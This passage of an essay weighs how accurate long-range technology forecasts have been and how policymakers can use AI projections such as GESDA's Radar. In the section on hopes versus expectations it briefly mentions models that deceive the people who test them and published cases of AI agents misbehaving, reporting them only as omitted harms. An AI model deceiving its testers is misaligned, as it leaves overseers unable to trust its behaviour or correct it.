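|---|---|---|
| Arrived between 2014 and 2026, as Fye and colleagues would require | 3 | 30% |
| Arrived by 2020 | 4 | 40% |
| Arrived by 2020, with half a point for the half-finished ones | 5 | 50% |
| At least half finished by 2020 | 6 | 60% |
| Still a promising direction for research | 9 | 90% |

Kott and Perconti used the last three rules and got 76%, 81% and 89%. A rule that counts a forecast as correct if the milestone arrives any time before the deadline also rewards overly cautious forecasts. Under such a rule, the 2019 roadmap would do well on its conversation and textbook milestones, which AI reached about ten years early, but a school that had planned around those dates would have been badly wrong.

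Measured accuracy also depends on who does the judging. The futurist Hines found that he, his colleagues and the editor Ed Cornish had been right about 67% of the time, and reports that the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 78%. Hines then reread Albright's study, which used outside judges, and described it as cold water in his face.

Muehlhauser's 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, lists other obstacles. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, so nobody can tell whether a 45% success rate is good. If they thought each event had an even chance, 45% is excellent. Hardly any study compares forecasts with a baseline, such as what a group of educated people would have guessed at the time. Without one, a forecaster can score 100% by making easy predictions, such as that the world's population will exceed five billion.

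Some old forecasts are too vague to include in a study of forecast accuracy. The 1964 Delphi panel expected "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988 but did not say how accurate they had to be. Others are precise, but the data needed to check them are missing. For a 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, the assessors found two sources that disagreed, one of which counted people from the age of 15. Muehlhauser commissioned a new study from Mullins on long-range forecasts and found that hard to learn from too. As far as he could tell, the organisers of the most prominent long-range studies had never checked their own forecasts. NISTEP deserves some credit for checking its own, whatever one thinks of its success rates.

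Despite these problems, Albright, Fye and colleagues, and Kott and Perconti all found that forecasts about computers or information did better than others, even though they used different forecasts, judges and rules. Armstrong and Sotala's distinction between "grind" and "insight" may explain this. People are quite good at predicting grind, progress that comes from hard work and money, but poor at predicting when someone will have a new idea. Their example of a problem that needed insight was the Riemann hypothesis, and they took its age as a hint that a proof was not close. Levent Alpöge and Claude proved it fourteen years later, in November 2026. If AI systems can supply some of the ideas, advances that used to depend on insight may start to follow computing power and money more closely, which would make them easier to forecast from trends. Old intuitions about which problems are hard might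 also become worthless.

### The case for projections that do not prescribe

Organisers of exercises like the Radar argue that describing possible advances without recommending any can show a range of futures, start a debate early, avoid false precision, and leave choices about values to politicians and the public.

The argument about debate is the strongest. An essay by Leonelli and Williams of the Technical University of Munich, published in *The future of research* for GESDA's 2026 Radar, describes what happens when governments wait. Once a technology exists, companies have an interest in keeping it as it is and its benefits are easy to see, so officials often write rules that accommodate it with minor adjustments, which the essay calls "policywashing". Household robots are still at a stage where debate could change their design, for example by settling who may see what their cameras record,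 but chatbots are past that stage because so many people already use them.

A forecast can also be useful without being accurate. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), a report for the US defence and intelligence agencies, describes accuracy as desirable but not necessarily required for a successful forecast. For example, a warning about a possible new weapon can be useful to a navy even if the navy spends money on a defence and never faces the weapon.

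The worry about false precision is also reasonable. AI Impacts gives a date of 2047, but two forms of the same question gave 2040 and 2057, so officials who remember only 2047 will overestimate how precise the forecast is.

These are good arguments for staying neutral about values, but they don't justify being vague. A forecaster can give question B a 30% chance without saying whether household robots are a good thing. A date with a wide range avoids false precision better than an undated adjective. The Radar has only one entry per sub-field and horizon, so it shows a narrower range than the OECD's four unweighted scenarios.

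### The case against them

Armstrong and Sotala define a prediction as something that constrains what people expect, so that they expect a different future after hearing it. By this test, many projections that look bold barely count as predictions. For example, any improvement in generative AI would fulfil the Radar's five-year entry on it, so the entry rules out almost nothing.

Researchers also have little reason to think hard about vague 25-year projections. If such a projection fails, nobody can show that it did, so the researcher's reputation does not suffer. Muehlhauser makes the same point about incentives in long-range forecasting generally.

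Another problem is that the exercises rely on senior academics, while much of the leading work on AI happens in companies. According to GESDA's *Radar Spotlight*, the 2024 edition draws on the insights of 2,100 scientists from 87 countries. Even a group that broad may know less about next year's models than a few hundred engineers in California. Established experts may also prefer familiar topics. The National Academies found one national foresight exercise insightful but "not particularly surprising", with too little attention to wild cards and to signs of which future was arriving.

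The most serious objection is that a projection can steer money towards whatever it describes. Sociologists of science and technology call research on this the sociology of expectations. It starts from the idea that statements about the future affect the present because people act on them. If a researcher promises that a method will work within ten years and a funder pays for it, the promise becomes a target that the laboratory has to meet. Other laboratories see the money and join in, even if they have doubts, because they don't want to be left behind. Students choose the subject, and rival methods lose staff.

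It is hard to detect when a projection has helped bring about the result it predicted. In a hypothetical case, two ways of giving robots a sense of touch are equally promising. Either has a 60% chance of working within ten years with €80 million, and a 20% chance with €20 million. A foresight report lists the first method as a coming breakthrough, so a ministry gives it €80 million and the other €20 million. The chance that only the listed method works is 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%, and the chance that only the other one works is 0.4 × 0.2 = 8%. The report is therefore six times as likely to look right as to look wrong. The same would be true if it had listed the other method, because the ministry would have given that one the €80 million.

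This casts some doubt on the best success rates in the studies of old forecasts. Kott and Perconti reached 89% by counting every statement that matched an active and productive area of research, but an army that reads forecasts can make an area active by funding it. They run the US Army's research laboratory, so they also have an interest in showing that such forecasts are worth having. Something similar may have happened in computing. In 1965 Gordon Moore noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a regular pace. Chip companies later planned their research around that pace, which probably helped to keep it going. The trends that Albright credits for the accuracy of computer forecasts were therefore partly the result of planning.

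Expectations about AI already shape public budgets. At the EU's annual budget conference in 2025, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that when the current budget was negotiated, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning ...". She now expected it in 2026. Whether or not she was right, such a large change in expectations within one budget period will affect spending.

The Radar's influence on research funding is unknown, and it is only one of many lists that funders read. GESDA acknowledges the risk in principle, warning that producing information about things that have not happened reduces the complexity of the future and may make it less open. A broader list would help, as would entries on approaches that the committee thinks are unlikely but important.

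### Expected or hoped for

Critics could fairly say that the Radar's AI brief presents some recommendations as expectations. It projects practical methods for ethical alignment and growing public trust in ten years, and aligned models as the standard in 25. The text around the timelines is more direct, and calls safety and alignment with human values "paramount" for trust. A government that reads "aligned models are standard by 2050" in a list of breakthroughs could easily mistake the committee's goal for its forecast.

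An advance can be both expected and desirable. A prediction in 1970 that most cars would have seat belts was a factual claim, and it was right. Alignment is a field of research with its own methods and results, and companies have commercial reasons to sell models that do what customers want, so the committee may sincerely expect these advances.

There are two ways to tell a hope from an expectation. The first is to ask what evidence would count against it. The AI brief doesn't define an aligned or trusted model, so this is unclear for its projections about them. The second is to look for unwelcome developments, since a committee reporting what it expected would include some. None of the AI brief's 12 entries describes a harm, such as models that deceive the people who test them, although OpenAI published cases of its agents misbehaving in 2026. The robotics brief does include unwelcome developments.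 It projects that the limits and cultural biases of language models in robots will become more visible within five years, and that academics will still have uneven access to data in ten years.

GESDA answers the charge by pointing to its method. To keep its own preferences out, it limits the Radar to scientific and technological advances and leaves its Sense-Making Labs to interpret them. In its current description of the method, GESDA also promises that the philosophical introductions to the Radar's five themes will set out the values at stake without choosing between them or prescribing a course of action.

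That promise covers only the introductions, though, and the disputed sentences are in the briefs. GESDA has a good rule for keeping values out of the interpretation but no obvious step for removing them from the projections. An editor could ask whether the opposite of each projection is also possible and, if so, print both. For example, an entry could say that by 2050 either aligned models are standard or developers still cannot reliably align their most capable models. Leonelli and Williams instead tell readers that their essay reflects their position as researchers from wealthy countries at a well-established university. Readers can allow for a bias they know about, and disclosing it is more realistic than expecting 13 AI researchers to have no opinion about whether AI should be safe.

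### What a policymaker can do with each kind

A list of undated or loosely dated possibilities, such as the Radar's, is useful for deciding what to ask about. A parliamentary committee could use the entry on household robots as a reason to invite the people who build them and ask what would have to happen first. It should not set a budget based on the entry alone. A ranking can help the committee choose which hearing to hold first, if its members know what it measures.

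Scenarios are useful for finding measures that make sense in all of them. *AI preparedness*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, looks for policies that would serve Europe whichever AI future unfolds. One is to hire AI experts into government at close to industry pay. These experts would be essential if AI progress accelerates, and if it stalls, the government would have overpaid some capable staff.

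Forecasts with probabilities allow a government to prepare for several arrival dates. Suppose a health ministry needs six years to write and pass safety rules for robots that lift patients. Its forecasters give a 10% chance that hospitals will start to use such robots by 2032, and a 50% chance by 2040. If the ministry plans for the median date, it will start in 2034 and have an even chance of being late. If it starts in 2026, the chance of being late is 10%. If being late would cost €50 million in accidents and delays, the earlier start saves an average of:

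(0.5 − 0.1) × €50 million = €20 million

Even if the ministry doesn't believe that the robots will come by 2032, it should therefore start now, unless rewriting early rules would cost more than €20 million.

A government can also tie action to measured capabilities instead of dates, by deciding in advance which result will trigger which step and then watching for that result. *Current and Potential Use of Technology Forecasting Tools in the Federal Government* (Sylak-Glassman, Williams and Gupta, 2016) studies what American agencies need from forecasts. It includes among those needs alerts for when a future that an agency has defined in advance becomes likely.

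The trigger has to leave the ministry enough time to prepare its rules. Suppose hospitals will buy a lifting robot once it succeeds in 99% of trials, and its odds of success double every two years, as in the household example. Going from 90% to 99% then takes about seven years, so a ministry that needs six years could wait for 90%. If the odds double every year, the same step takes three and a half years and the rules would be late. A trigger at 50% would leave more than six and a half years even at the faster rate, but it would also make the ministry more likely to start work on a technology that stalls.

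A trigger based on a single test can fail, because companies can train their systems for that test and its owners may stop running it. The ministry should therefore use more than one measure and pay for at least one itself.

Plans based on AI projections need regular revision. *Case Studies On Forecasting For Innovative Technologies* (2015), a study of forecasts about health technology, found that frequent revisions improve accuracy. New Space Economy recommends adding earlier checkpoints to long-range claims. A projection for 2040 should include signs to expect by 2028, 2032 and 2036, and forecasters should revise it if those signs don't appear.

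For AI, an annual review may be too slow. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months, so a ministry that planned to act at 10% but checked only once a year could have learned long afterwards that the score had passed that level. Publication adds further delay. In 2023, British officials developed their first scenarios for AI in 2030, but they did not publish them until April 2025. The new set, *AI Scenarios 2030*, followed in June 2026.

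Forecasters learn most from the versions that failed, so when they revise a projection, they should keep every edition public with its date and original wording. The Radar's missing AI entries from 2021 would now be the most instructive ones GESDA has.
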